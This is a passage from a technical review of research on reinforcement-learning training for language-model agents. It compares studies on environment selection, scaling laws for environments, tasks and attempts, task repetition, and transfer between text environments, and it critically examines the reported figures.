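Training on the 30 selected environments gave better results than training on the full pool, even when the pool supplied almost six times as many tasks. In environments that need only one reply, the lead over that larger run was just half a point, which could easily be chance. The lead was clearer in environments that take several rounds, but that score depends on only ten environments.

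In the same table, with 256 tasks from each environment, the full pool beat the 30 random environments by 2.6 points on single replies and 2.7 over several rounds. When both runs had 7,680 tasks in total, the full pool scored about the same as the random 30. More environments therefore helped somewhat when total training grew with them, but selection achieved as much or more with far less training.

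Avoiding conflict seems to have been the most important part of the selection. When Zhu and colleagues ignored conflict, they ended up with 34 environments, and the model scored 18.5 and 6.8, hardly better than with a random set. Ignoring similarity instead gave 41 environments and scores of 18.6 and 11.0. Choosing 30 environments with varied text descriptions gave scores of 16.3 and 8.3, no better overall than choosing at random. Choosing 30 with varied code gave 18.6 and 9.9.

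InternVL3, an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family, also scored higher with the selected set (18.3 and 11.8) than with the random set (13.4 and 8.4). The researchers had not repeated the selection for that model, so the conflicts they measured are probably not specific to Qwen.

These scores do not fit the earlier ones from the same study. With 256 tasks per environment, training on 60 unselected environments gave a held-out score of 36.4%, far above the 21.0% and 12.2% from the selected 30. Zhu and colleagues say they measured all their held-out results on the same 30 held-out environments, and they don't explain the difference. The two experiments may have used different settings or ways of averaging, so comparisons within each are more reliable than comparisons between them.

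### Why the results differ

| Study | Environments compared | What stayed the same | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1, 4, 16 and 256 text puzzles | Training settings | 50 held-out puzzle environments | Every larger set did better |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | 1 and 4 kinds of coding task | 20,000 tasks in total | Programming and mathematics benchmarks | Four did better in mathematics and on programming pass@10, slightly worse on pass@1 |
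| Xu and colleagues | 50, 75 and 85 sets of tools | Imitation and RL procedure | BFCL multi-turn tasks | Every larger set did better |
| Zhu and colleagues, first experiment | Increasing numbers of image environments | 7,680 tasks in total | Image environments | No steady improvement |
| Zhu and colleagues, second experiment | Up to 160 image environments | 256 tasks per environment | 30 held-out image environments | Best with 60, much worse with 160 |

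The amount of training doesn't explain why 256 puzzles helped and 160 image environments hurt. Zeng and colleagues had used about 200 tasks per environment by step 400, and Zhu and colleagues used 256. Both studies made 16 attempts at each task. However, Zeng and colleagues counted only tasks whose attempts earned different rewards, while Zhu and colleagues used ordinary GRPO, which also counts tasks where every attempt fails. Zhu and colleagues' model initially solved fewer than one task in six, so it probably learned nothing from many of the 256.

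The images are a more likely cause. Zhu and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts and found that the model mostly misread the picture or misunderstood how its actions would change the game. Adding a text description of the picture raised the untrained model's success rate on held-out single-reply environments from 13.8% to 30.6%. A model that misreads a board may still win by luck, and training then reinforces what it did, which is unlikely to help in another game. The RLVE models received every puzzle as text, a format well covered in their pretraining.

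The RLVE environments also have more in common with each other than the image environments in the other study do. Each RLVE puzzle requires one written answer, and careful step-by-step working helps with nearly all of them. The image environments range from questions about a single picture to card games and exploring connected rooms. Patient exploration helps in the rooms but not with a question that allows only one reply, so a habit that earns reward in one environment can lose it in another.

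RLVE's adjustment of difficulty may have contributed, since Zeng and colleagues got consistently worse results from 256 environments without it. But when Zhu and colleagues applied the same method to their 30 selected environments, scores rose only from 21.0 to 21.2 on single replies and from 12.2 to 13.7 over several rounds. They did not try it on the full pool, where overly hard environments might do more damage.

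The two results may also conflict less than they appear to. Zeng and colleagues tested no number between 16 and 256, so their experiment would have missed a peak at 60 environments as long as the score at 256 was still above the score at 16. Each study also added environments in only one order, so the decline after 60 in the image experiment could have come from a few disruptive environments added later. If so, removing those few might work better than stopping at 60.

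Commercial training mixtures probably combine features of both studies. The model reads code repositories and databases as text, but an agent operating copied websites often works from screenshots and must take many steps. Developers have more reason to check for performance drops on other tasks when they add such websites to a large mixture than when they add another text puzzle.

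## How quickly do returns diminish, compared with adding tasks or attempts?

Zeng and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues each tested only a few environment counts, so it is hard to tell how quickly the benefit of adding more shrinks. To measure this, He and colleagues trained models on between 8 and 256 environments and fitted a curve to the results, then did the same for the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task. On their curves, adding environments brings the largest returns and adding attempts the smallest. However, some of their success rates rise far more slowly than the curves predict.

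### Varying one quantity at a time

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B's base model on mathematics tasks that it could solve with the help of Python code. The number of environments rose 32-fold, from 8 to 256, while the 10,240 tasks stayed the same. This was possible because one task can fit many environments, 41 on average. In one environment the Python tool keeps variables between calls, and in another it clears them. A third blocks the numerical library NumPy, and a fourth cuts off output after 200 characters, so the model has to print long results in pieces.

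Every run drew 256,000 pairs of a task and an environment, made eight attempts at each pair, and updated the model 1,000 times. With 8 environments, the model practised 32,000 pairs in each, and with 256 it practised 1,000 in each. Spreading this fixed amount of training over more environments raised the scores, whereas doing so brought no steady improvement in Zhu and colleagues' first experiment.

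To measure the effect of tasks, He and colleagues kept 256 environments and increased the number of tasks from 320 to 10,240, while holding the total number of attempts constant. To measure the effect of attempts, they fixed the numbers of environments and tasks and increased the attempts per environment-task pair from 1 to 32. The run with 32 attempts per pair generated about 32 times as much text as the run with 1, which gave extra attempts an advantage that extra environments and tasks did not have.

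The matching is less exact for the smallest runs. Eight environments and 10,240 tasks make only 81,920 pairs, so a run with 256,000 draws must draw each pair about three times, although He and colleagues describe drawing each pair once. It is also unclear what a model could learn under GRPO from one attempt per pair, since a group of one has no other rewards to compare against.

### What the fitted curves imply

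The curve has the same form for environments, tasks and attempts:

*L* = *K*·*D*^(−α) + *L*∞

*D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts per pair, and *K* is a constant. *L*, the error, is minus the natural logarithm of the success rate, so it falls as the model improves. A success rate of 25% gives an *L* of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives 0. *L*∞ is the error that would remain however large *D* became. He and colleagues estimate it at about 0.10, or a success rate of 90%. The rest of *L* is the removable error, and each doubling of *D* multiplies it by 2^(−α).

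| What increases | Exponent α | Removable error eliminated by a doubling | Increase needed to halve the removable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts per pair | 0.11 | 7% | 545 times |

The estimate of 545 times as many attempts is very sensitive to the exponent. Within the stated margin of error, halving the removable error could take from about 200 to 2,200 times as many attempts. No increase in that range is practical for a developer who already makes eight attempts at each task. When He and colleagues gave every run the same amount of text or computing, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07 or 0.08, while the other two exponents barely changed.

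Even if each doubling of the number of environments removes the same percentage of the error, each added environment helps less, because each doubling requires twice as many new environments as the last. Suppose a model trained on 100 environments succeeds 33% of the time, and its results follow the law exactly.

| Environments | Success rate | Gain in points | Gain per added environment |
|---|---|---|---|
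| 100 | 33.3% | – | – |
| 200 | 42.6% | 9.3 | 0.093 |
| 400 | 51.4% | 8.7 | 0.044 |
| 800 | 59.1% | 7.7 | 0.019 |

On the fitted curve, the reduction in *L* from one more environment is proportional to *D*^(−1.41), so the 1,000th environment reduces *L* by about one twenty-sixth as much as the 100th. This comparison extends the curve well beyond the data, since the fits included at most 384 environments.

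The order of the exponents was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task that He and colleagues tested. These included Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, a Llama model, training with PPO instead of GRPO, and tasks in coding, websites, apps and search. The values of the exponents varied, with the one for environments ranging from 0.35 to 0.46 in the published results and rising slightly with model size. He and colleagues claim only that the order holds, and expect that the values could change for the largest models.

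### New worlds and new versions of old ones

The exponent of 0.41 is weak evidence about the value of adding another website or codebase. All the mathematics environments are versions of a single Python tool, so under He and colleagues' definitions they are structural variants of one world. The pools for coding, websites and apps contain only a few worlds each, such as the 11 repositories for coding and five sites for the web.

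To separate the effects of worlds and variants, He and colleagues changed the mix of the two while keeping the number of environments at 64 and holding the number of tasks and the amount of training constant. One coding run used 64 variants of a single repository, and another used eight variants of each of eight repositories. The table gives success rates in percent. The coding and app tests used repositories and apps that were absent from training, while the web tests used new tasks on the same five sites.

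| Worlds | Variants of each | Coding | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 32 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 28.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 31.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 26.1 | 36.5 | – |

Replacing variants with new worlds helped every time, and this result doesn't depend on fitting a curve. But the gains shrank quickly. In coding, going from one repository to two added 4.4 points, while going from four to eight added only 0.9. This may be partly because each repository had fewer variants as the number of repositories grew.

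From these results, He and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structural variants, so doubling the number of worlds would remove 26% of the removable error, and doubling the number of variants would remove 18%. The exponent for variants is about the same as for tasks, which ranges from 0.24 to 0.27, so the advantage of environments over tasks comes mostly from new worlds. With four worlds and 16 variants of each, doubling the number of worlds helped about as much as tripling the number of variants.

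New content had hardly any effect when He and colleagues changed only the random seeds in otherwise identical mathematics environments. The exponent was 0.07, so halving the removable error would take about 20,000 times as much content.

The estimate for worlds is based on only a few. A separate coding experiment with 1 to 11 repositories gave a similar exponent, 0.46. Both experiments used far fewer worlds than the hundreds of copied websites a developer might have, so neither shows whether the trend continues that far.

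Variants eventually run out too. The generators combine four ways of interacting, four families of tools, three output formats and eight kinds of state or error behaviour, which makes 384 possible combinations. To get more, someone has to design a new feature.

### Why extra tasks need enough environments

With only a few environments, adding tasks barely raised the success rate. Suppose a developer writes 10,000 bug reports for one repository. The model practises on many different bugs, but it always edits files with the same commands and reads test results in the same format. If a new repository uses a different format for test results, another 10,000 bug reports from the old one won't teach the model to read it.

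Some of this effect comes from the choice of scale. Because *L* is a logarithm, reducing it by 0.1 raises a success rate of 10% to about 11%, but raises 40% to about 44%. A model trained on few environments starts with a lower success rate, so an equally useful set of new tasks would seem to help it less when measured in percentage points.

He and colleagues include a term in their law for the interaction between environments and tasks, but its effect is small. With their published constants, increasing the number of tasks from 320 to 10,240 lowers *L* by about 0.05 with 8 environments and 0.06 with 256. They describe environment diversity as a prerequisite for task diversity, but their formula supports a weaker claim.

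### Success rates that don't fit the law

Before the main experiments, He and colleagues tested different numbers of environments, tasks and attempts on the same model and the same kind of task, to decide how many of each to use when varying something else. They chose 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 attempts. The table shows the success rate when one of these numbers was smaller or larger.

| What varied | A quarter of the chosen number | Half | Chosen number | Double |
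|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 28.1% | 30.4% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Tasks | 27.9% | 29.8% | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| Attempts per pair | 25.4% | 28.6% | 30.6% | 31.0% |

According to the law, each doubling of environments should remove 25% of the removable error, raising the success rate from 28% to about 55% by the last column. The measured rate reached only 31.5%, and the three doublings removed roughly 7%, 2% and 1% of the removable error.

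Changing *L*∞ wouldn't solve the problem, because under the law each doubling reduces *L* by about three quarters as much as the previous doubling did, whatever the value of *L*∞. In the calibration, each doubling reduced *L* by only about a third as much as the one before.

The calibration doesn't show the claimed order either. An eightfold increase in attempts added 5.6 points, while the same increase in environments or tasks added about 3.4. Doubling the chosen number of environments or tasks added 0.3 points, and doubling the chosen number of attempts added 0.4.

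Another experiment has the same problem. He and colleagues compared a pool of 16 mathematics environments, selected to include every available feature, with a general pool of 256. The success rate was 27.8% with the smaller pool and 34.5% with the larger one. Under the law, 16 times as many environments should have raised the rate from 27.8% to about 62%. The 16 environments were probably more varied than a random set of that size, but this is unlikely to explain why the larger pool fell 27 points short of the prediction.

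The calibration may have used different training settings, but the paper mentions none, and all three rows show a success rate of about 31% at the chosen values. If the calibration is right, adding environments of this kind has almost no benefit after the first 128 or so, but the fitted curves suggest that the benefit continues well past that point. The evidence for new worlds is stronger because He and colleagues published the underlying success rates, which rise in all three domains.

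### How much generated data a model can use

He et al. tested nine ways of using a language model to generate environments, tasks or attempts, and mixed the output with what they call real data. They first estimated how much one generated item was worth when half the mix was generated. They then increased the generated share until the success rate fell 5% below the rate with real data alone, for example from 40% to 38%.

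| What the method generates | Method | Value compared with a real item | Generated items per real item at the limit | Generated share at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | AWM | 0.71 | 9.4 | 90% |
| Tasks | AutoPlay | 0.54 | 3.4 | 77% |
| Attempts | SWiRL | 0.34 | 1.4 | 58% |

Other methods for generating the same kind of item gave similar results. Tasks from RLVE, for example, had a value of 0.57.

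They attribute the differences to how thoroughly something outside the model checks the output. A generated environment is a program, and running it exposes many of its errors. A generated task needs only a checkable answer, so a generator can produce thousands of valid tasks that are too easy or too similar. Generated attempts reflect the model's own habits, so training on them reinforces its mistakes as well as its skills. As the generated share grew, generated attempts diverged from real data faster than generated tasks or environments did.

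The tests behind these limits used mathematics tasks and compared different kinds of machine-made data. Even the mathematics problems in the "real" pool were synthetic, and He and colleagues got the pool's 256 environments by removing duplicates from a generator's 2,048 outputs. The limits therefore don't show how many generated environments a developer can add to ones that people built by hand.

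The limit for tasks also contains an error. In a second set of estimates, performance falls back to the real-data level at a ratio of 4.0 but is already 5% below that level at a ratio of 3.4. A falling curve must reach the real-data level before it drops below it. The limits for environments and attempts don't have this problem, though a better generator or filter could change all three limits.

### Dividing a budget

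He and colleagues combine the exponents with the value of generated data and the cost of each item to get a rule for spending a larger budget. If the total budget is *C*, the number of environments grows in proportion to *C*^0.34, tasks to *C*^0.27, model size to *C*^0.26 and attempts per pair to *C*^0.13. With ten times the budget, a developer would use 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, a model 1.8 times as large and 1.3 times as many attempts per pair.

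They fitted the rule to smaller models with at most a quarter of the budget, then tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model. The rule gave an allocation of 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts per pair. With that allocation, the model reached a success rate of 51.3%, close to the predicted 51.7%. Using almost all of the same budget for attempts gave 42.9%, and dividing the data budget evenly among environments, tasks and attempts gave 47.3%. Since the generators could make only 384 different structures, 116 of the 500 environments reused existing structures in different worlds.

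The test is evidence against spending nearly everything on attempts, but the rule does not follow from the equations behind it. He and colleagues assume each item has a fixed price and total spending is the sum of these costs. Under their rule, a budget ten times larger would buy at most 2.2 times as much of any item, leaving more than three quarters of the money unspent.

Their equations also imply the opposite order of growth. As the budget grows, attempts should increase fastest and environments slowest, because in the solution they derive, the quantity with the smallest exponent grows fastest. Returns to environments are steep, so the error from having too few of them soon becomes small, and extra money does more to reduce errors that fall slowly. Even so, with the published constants and the largest budget, the equations assign about half the money to environments.

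The recommendation also depends on price. A generated structural variant costs about $4.10 and a generated task about $0.18. Outside mathematics the two have similar exponents, so He and colleagues recommend spending on tasks first. They rank new worlds above both, but only if a world costs less than about $40. They acknowledge that a repository with working tests probably costs more than that, and a copied website costs $20,000, which is 500 times the $40 limit.

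The $40 limit applies only to very small training runs. By He and colleagues' conversion, their largest budget equals about 160 hours on one H100 processor, or roughly $400. For a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing, the same improvement could justify a much higher price.

### When more attempts are worth making

Making more attempts at each task may add little variety, but it gives a more reliable estimate of which behaviour to reinforce. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how many attempts to make at each problem when the set of problems is fixed. If the total number of attempts is also fixed, more attempts per problem means fewer weight updates. With 32 problems in each batch, a total of one million attempts allows about 3,900 updates at 8 attempts per problem, but only 61 at 512.

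In experiments that trained models on mathematics problems for about 120,000 hours on H200 processors, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the computing budget and then levelled off. On problems that the original model solved 30–60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and 2,048 attempts did no better. With 500 different problems instead of 6,000, the best number was 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

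Some problems were hard enough that the original model solved them in at most one attempt out of 16. On these, the best number of attempts per problem levelled off earlier, even though a small group of attempts usually contains no success. Large groups use many attempts on problems that the model still can't solve, while smaller groups allow more updates, which helps the model improve on problems where it sometimes succeeds. However, larger groups increased the number of hard problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts, so the best choice depends on whether a developer wants wider coverage or a higher average score.

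Cheng and colleagues also found that training on one problem could undo progress on another. The pass rate on some problems fell to near zero, even though the original model had solved them fairly often. Progress was more even across problems when they used 128 attempts per problem instead of 8 and kept the total number of attempts the same. More attempts per problem may therefore reduce the kind of conflict that Zhu and colleagues found between image environments, though Cheng and colleagues studied only mathematics.

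These results qualify He and colleagues' low ranking of attempts. A developer with a fixed set of tasks and a growing budget should make more attempts at each task, often far more than the 32 in He and colleagues' main experiment. But Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether new tasks or environments would have helped more, and they attribute the eventual plateau to the fixed set of problems.

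### How often a model can repeat the same tasks

A developer can also reuse tasks instead of adding new ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, keeping the total amount of training constant while reducing the number of different problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance, but repeating each one 100 times caused the model to overfit. This suggests that 2,000 problems repeated 25 times would be about as good as 50,000 different ones, while 500 repeated 100 times would be worse.

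This could also explain why extra tasks helped in He and colleagues' experiments. Every run drew 256,000 pairs, so a model trained on 320 tasks saw each task 800 times, while one trained on 10,240 saw each 25 times. Almost all of that range is more repetition than Tan and colleagues found to be safe. Much of the gain from adding tasks may have come from avoiding overfitting, which a shorter run with fewer tasks might also have avoided.

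The calibration fits this explanation. Doubling the tasks from 10,240 to 20,480 reduced the repetitions to about 12 and raised the success rate by only 0.3 points. However, He and colleagues repeated tasks in different environments, which may be less harmful than repeating them in the same one.

Yang, Bai and colleagues had plenty of tasks by this standard, since the model would see each of their 2,550 tasks about five times in 200 training steps. The limit of 25 may differ for long tasks with tools, where a model could either memorise a sequence of commands or take a different route on each attempt.

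Repeating mathematics problems also doesn't replace training on other subjects. In the same study, Tan and colleagues found that mathematics training improved scores on unfamiliar mathematics tests but had little effect on programming or science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

### Returns to more training

Adding tasks often means training for longer. Tan and colleagues measured the combined effect using Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The failure rate fell as a power of the number of problems, and larger models improved faster. According to their fitted formula, doubling the number of problems removes about 9% of the 72-billion-parameter base model's failures and about 3% of the 7-billion-parameter base model's. Increasing model size helped less above 32 billion parameters.

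These percentages are not directly comparable with those of He and colleagues, who use the logarithm of the success rate and exclude error they consider irreducible. But both groups found larger exponents in larger models, so results from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters may underestimate how much the largest models gain from each doubling.

Other studies that Cheng and colleagues cite found that reward follows an S-shaped curve as training continues, rising quickly before it levels off. The middle of such a curve looks like a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart like this, in which roughly 100 times as much RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. Using about 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised the score from about 20% to 80%.

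Large increases in RL were affordable at first because RL was a small part of the training cost. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the combined cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, the same increase multiplies the combined cost by 5.5.

Later training steps can also take more compute than earlier ones, because the model's answers get longer. As DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, the average answer grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens, or word fragments. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. Returns to compute can therefore diminish even if the model keeps learning as much from each step.

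## Which features of an environment decide how far learning transfers?

What a model learns in one environment may transfer to unfamiliar settings much better than what it learns in another, even after the same amount of training. He et al. found that a new repository generally added more than a new version of an old one, but that finding doesn't help a developer choose between, say, a simulated shop and a logic puzzle. To compare environments directly, researchers can train a copy of a model in each environment and test every copy in all the others.

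### Long descriptions and difficult plans

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this with four text environments in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study led by researchers at Meta. WebShop is an imitation online shop where the model looks for a product that fits a request. Sokoban is a grid puzzle where the model pushes a box onto a target square without getting the box stuck. ALFWorld simulates a home, with tasks such as putting a clean mug on a desk. SciWorld simulates a laboratory. Its actions are similar to ALFWorld's, but there are more of them and the procedures are longer.

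The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. A score near zero can't fall much, so they first prepared two better versions of the model. They trained one with 20 steps of RL in WebShop, and the other to imitate expert demonstrations in SciWorld and the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of each version for 150 steps in a single environment and ran every experiment three times.

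The study measured two properties of each environment over 128 attempts by the imitation-trained version. State information richness is the average number of characters in the text describing the state. Planning complexity is the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. The table compares these measurements with the later changes in that version's success rates, in percentage points.

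| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Gain in that environment | Average loss in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | 6.7 |

All 12 scores in unfamiliar environments fell, so the better training environments in this experiment are the ones that lowered scores less. Training in SciWorld or Sokoban lowered them least, and both environments combine long descriptions with long attempts. WebShop has long descriptions but shorter attempts, and ALFWorld has much shorter descriptions. Another table in the paper gives a lower WebShop score for the model trained in ALFWorld, which would make ALFWorld's average loss even larger.

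Four environments are too few to tell whether richness or planning complexity matters more. If we rank the environments by how well they preserved other skills, the ranking has a correlation of 0.4 with richness and 0.6 with planning complexity. The order reverses if we use the size of the losses instead, with correlations of about 0.75 and 0.28. Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive" because so few environments were available.

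The planning measure also depends mostly on how often the model fails. The imitation-trained version succeeded in 14% of its Sokoban tests. At that rate, failures would account for 43 of the 44 steps in Sokoban's average, and a successful attempt would take about seven steps. The same calculation gives about eight steps for a success in WebShop and about 14 in ALFWorld and SciWorld. Sokoban therefore scores high because it was hard for this model, and with a stronger model it might rate as no more complex than WebShop.

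### Why a puzzle did better than a simulated home

Training in Sokoban lowered the model's score in SciWorld from 18.0% to 13.0%, and training in ALFWorld lowered it further, to 10.0%. Yet ALFWorld has more in common with SciWorld, since both involve picking up objects, opening containers and moving between rooms. Liu and colleagues conclude that realism and similar wording matter less than how much a model has to read and plan. Their version of Sokoban lists the coordinates of every wall and object, and the model has to work out which ones matter for its next move. It also has to think ahead because some moves are irreversible. ALFWorld's descriptions are short, so the model has less to sort through.

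Another possible reason is that the model learned more in ALFWorld, where its success rate rose by 61 points, compared with 36 in Sokoban. A model that changes more to suit one environment may lose more elsewhere. To test this, the researchers trained the model in Sokoban for 300 steps, which raised its gain there to 68 points. It then scored 36.9% in WebShop, still well above the ALFWorld model's 30.5%, but 9.7% in SciWorld, slightly below the ALFWorld model's 10.0%. Training in Sokoban still hurt performance elsewhere less overall, but its advantage in SciWorld, the paper's most striking example, disappeared once the gains were similar.

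### Distracting text, written reasoning and earlier training

Liu and colleagues also changed the amount of text directly. In half of the training attempts, they added details irrelevant to the goal, such as a wall's colour or a monitor in the house showing a page from the shop. They recommend adding more of this text until the model's performance in its training environment drops significantly.

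The added text raised 11 of the 15 scores in unfamiliar environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. It had little effect in the training environments. The largest improvement was in WebShop, where one model trained in Sokoban scored 24.8% instead of 15.0%. Only one of the 15 scores ended up higher than before RL, so the method mostly made the drops caused by RL smaller.

This is better evidence than a comparison of four environments, because the tasks and graders stayed the same. But it supports a slightly different claim from the one about richness, because the extra text contained nothing useful and the model may have benefited from learning to ignore distractions. A long product page full of details the model needs might not have the same effect. The result suggests that developers can get some of the benefit of a better environment by making a small change to an existing one.

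Reasoning in writing before each action had a larger effect. Without this step, a model can learn shortcuts that work only in its training environment. Models trained and tested without it scored lower in unfamiliar environments in 13 of 17 comparisons. In the worst case, a model trained in ALFWorld scored 1.0% in WebShop, compared with 30.5% when it used written reasoning. Scores in the training environment did not reliably predict this loss. In Sokoban, the imitation-trained model gained 61 points without written reasoning and only 36 with it, but the version without reasoning did worse in all three other environments.

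How much RL in one environment lowered the model's score in another also depended on its earlier training. After RL in Sokoban, the version with no imitation stage fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in WebShop, while the imitation-trained version fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The imitation stage had included WebShop but not Sokoban, where the pattern reversed. After RL in WebShop, the version with imitation training fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in Sokoban, while the version without it barely changed.

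### Transfer to harder tasks and to new environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used WebShop, ALFWorld and three other environments. In SearchQA, the model answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items from a Minecraft-like game, and in BabyAI, it moves around a small grid to find objects or open doors.

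They first tested transfer within each environment by dividing its tasks into easy and hard ones, based on how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did. The table shows that model's scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
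| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks gave over 90% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. Much of what the model needed to learn was probably how the environment works, which it can learn from easy tasks. The share was 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA, where hard questions may need better search strategies or facts that the model lacks. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks and then hard ones. That order gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, so it's a reasonable choice but not always the best one.

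Transfer to other environments was far weaker. The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the other four. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. This table shows the larger model's changes in points.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
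| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Training in SearchQA helped more in WebShop than in SearchQA itself, and the model's attempts suggest why. Before training, it tended to paste the shopper's entire request into the search bar, which returned many irrelevant products. Practice with a search engine taught it to search for the important details and pick out what it needed from the results. This skill is useful in both environments, even though one involves shopping and the other answering questions.

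Some skills didn't carry over. A language model classified the failed attempts, and in WebShop it attributed 4.3% of failures to forgetting or contradicting earlier steps when the agent had trained there, compared with 21.9% when the agent had trained elsewhere. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that handling large amounts of information is a skill that needs practice.

In both studies, an environment's effect on performance elsewhere depends on the model. Training on TextCraft gave Xi and colleagues' smaller model the worst transfer, an average loss of 0.7 points on other environments, but gave the larger model the best, an average gain of 6.7 points. ALFWorld was the most damaging environment for Liu and colleagues' imitation-trained Llama model, but it produced modest average gains for both Qwen models. One difference is that the Llama model had just trained on some of the test environments,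 so it could lose skills it had recently learned.

### An explanation that a student project did not confirm

After training in BabyAI, the larger Qwen model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's interface, which lists the valid actions at every step. They argue that the model came to rely on this list and could no longer choose actions properly without it. They based this on reading the model's attempts and didn't train a model in BabyAI without the list. The smaller model also trained with the list, yet its WebShop score rose by 13 points.

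Two Stanford students ran the missing experiment as a course project, training one copy of the 3-billion-parameter model with the list and another with only a few general examples of valid actions. In BabyAI, both copies improved equally, from 27.3% to about 32%. Neither improved in ALFWorld, where both scored 1.3%, the same as the untrained model. Removing the list in BabyAI tests didn't cause the trained models' scores to drop sharply, and adding a similar list in ALFWorld didn't help them.

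The project is evidence against the idea that the list makes BabyAI skills hard to transfer, but it doesn't establish what happened in WebShop, which the students did not test. A score of 1.3% is one success in 80 games, so it had little room to fall. The students also had only one full training run for each version of the interface, and their gains in BabyAI were about a fifth as large as those Xi and colleagues reported for the same model.

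### One environment after another

A developer can also train a model in one environment and add another afterward. Xi and colleagues tried all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments with the larger model. Training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by only 2 points on average. For example, the WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3 after training in TextCraft. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA.

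They also say that the score in the second environment was at least as high as after training there alone. Their table supports this for five of the 20 pairs. In the other 15 the score was lower, and the average over all 20 was 2.3 points lower. A model trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 after training in BabyAI alone. Earlier training therefore usually did little harm but seldom helped the model in the second environment.

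The order of training affected scores more in environments other than the two used for training. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, while the reverse order gave 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with BabyAI works better because it gives more feedback.

They also trained the model in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed together. They describe the final scores as comparable, though long sequences caused more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. They show this comparison only as a chart and tested only a few of the 120 possible orders. A mixture is simpler to plan because the developer doesn't have to choose an order, but these results don't suggest that a developer has to retrain from scratch to add a new environment.

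### Difficulty that rises with the model

A model can only transfer what it learns in an environment, and it learns nothing from tasks that it always solves or always fails. In RLVE, Zeng and colleagues therefore use a simple rule to adjust the difficulty of each environment.

Each environment has its own range of difficulty levels, starting at level 0. The system draws tasks from this range and records how often the model succeeds at the highest level. After at least 128 attempts at that level, the system adds the next level if the success rate is 90% or more. The count then restarts, whether or not a level was added. The range never covers more than four levels, so once the model masters level 5, tasks come from levels 3 to 6.

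Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with fixed ranges of levels 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100 by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. A sorting task at level *d* has a list of roughly 3 × 1.1^*d* numbers, which is about three numbers at level 1, 20 at level 20 and 41,000 at level 100.

With levels 0–1, the model soon solved every task, so no tasks had mixed rewards any longer and learning stopped. With levels 0–100, about half of the sorting tasks had more than 350 numbers, far too many for the model to sort by hand. It still learned from the easier tasks, but most of its attempts were wasted.

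Levels 0–20 were a better choice, and they had an advantage because the test tasks came from exactly that range. Even so, the adaptive rule did about as well or better on new tasks from the training environment, and it scored higher in the 50 held-out environments. Suitable difficulty therefore improved performance in new environments as well as in the one used for training.

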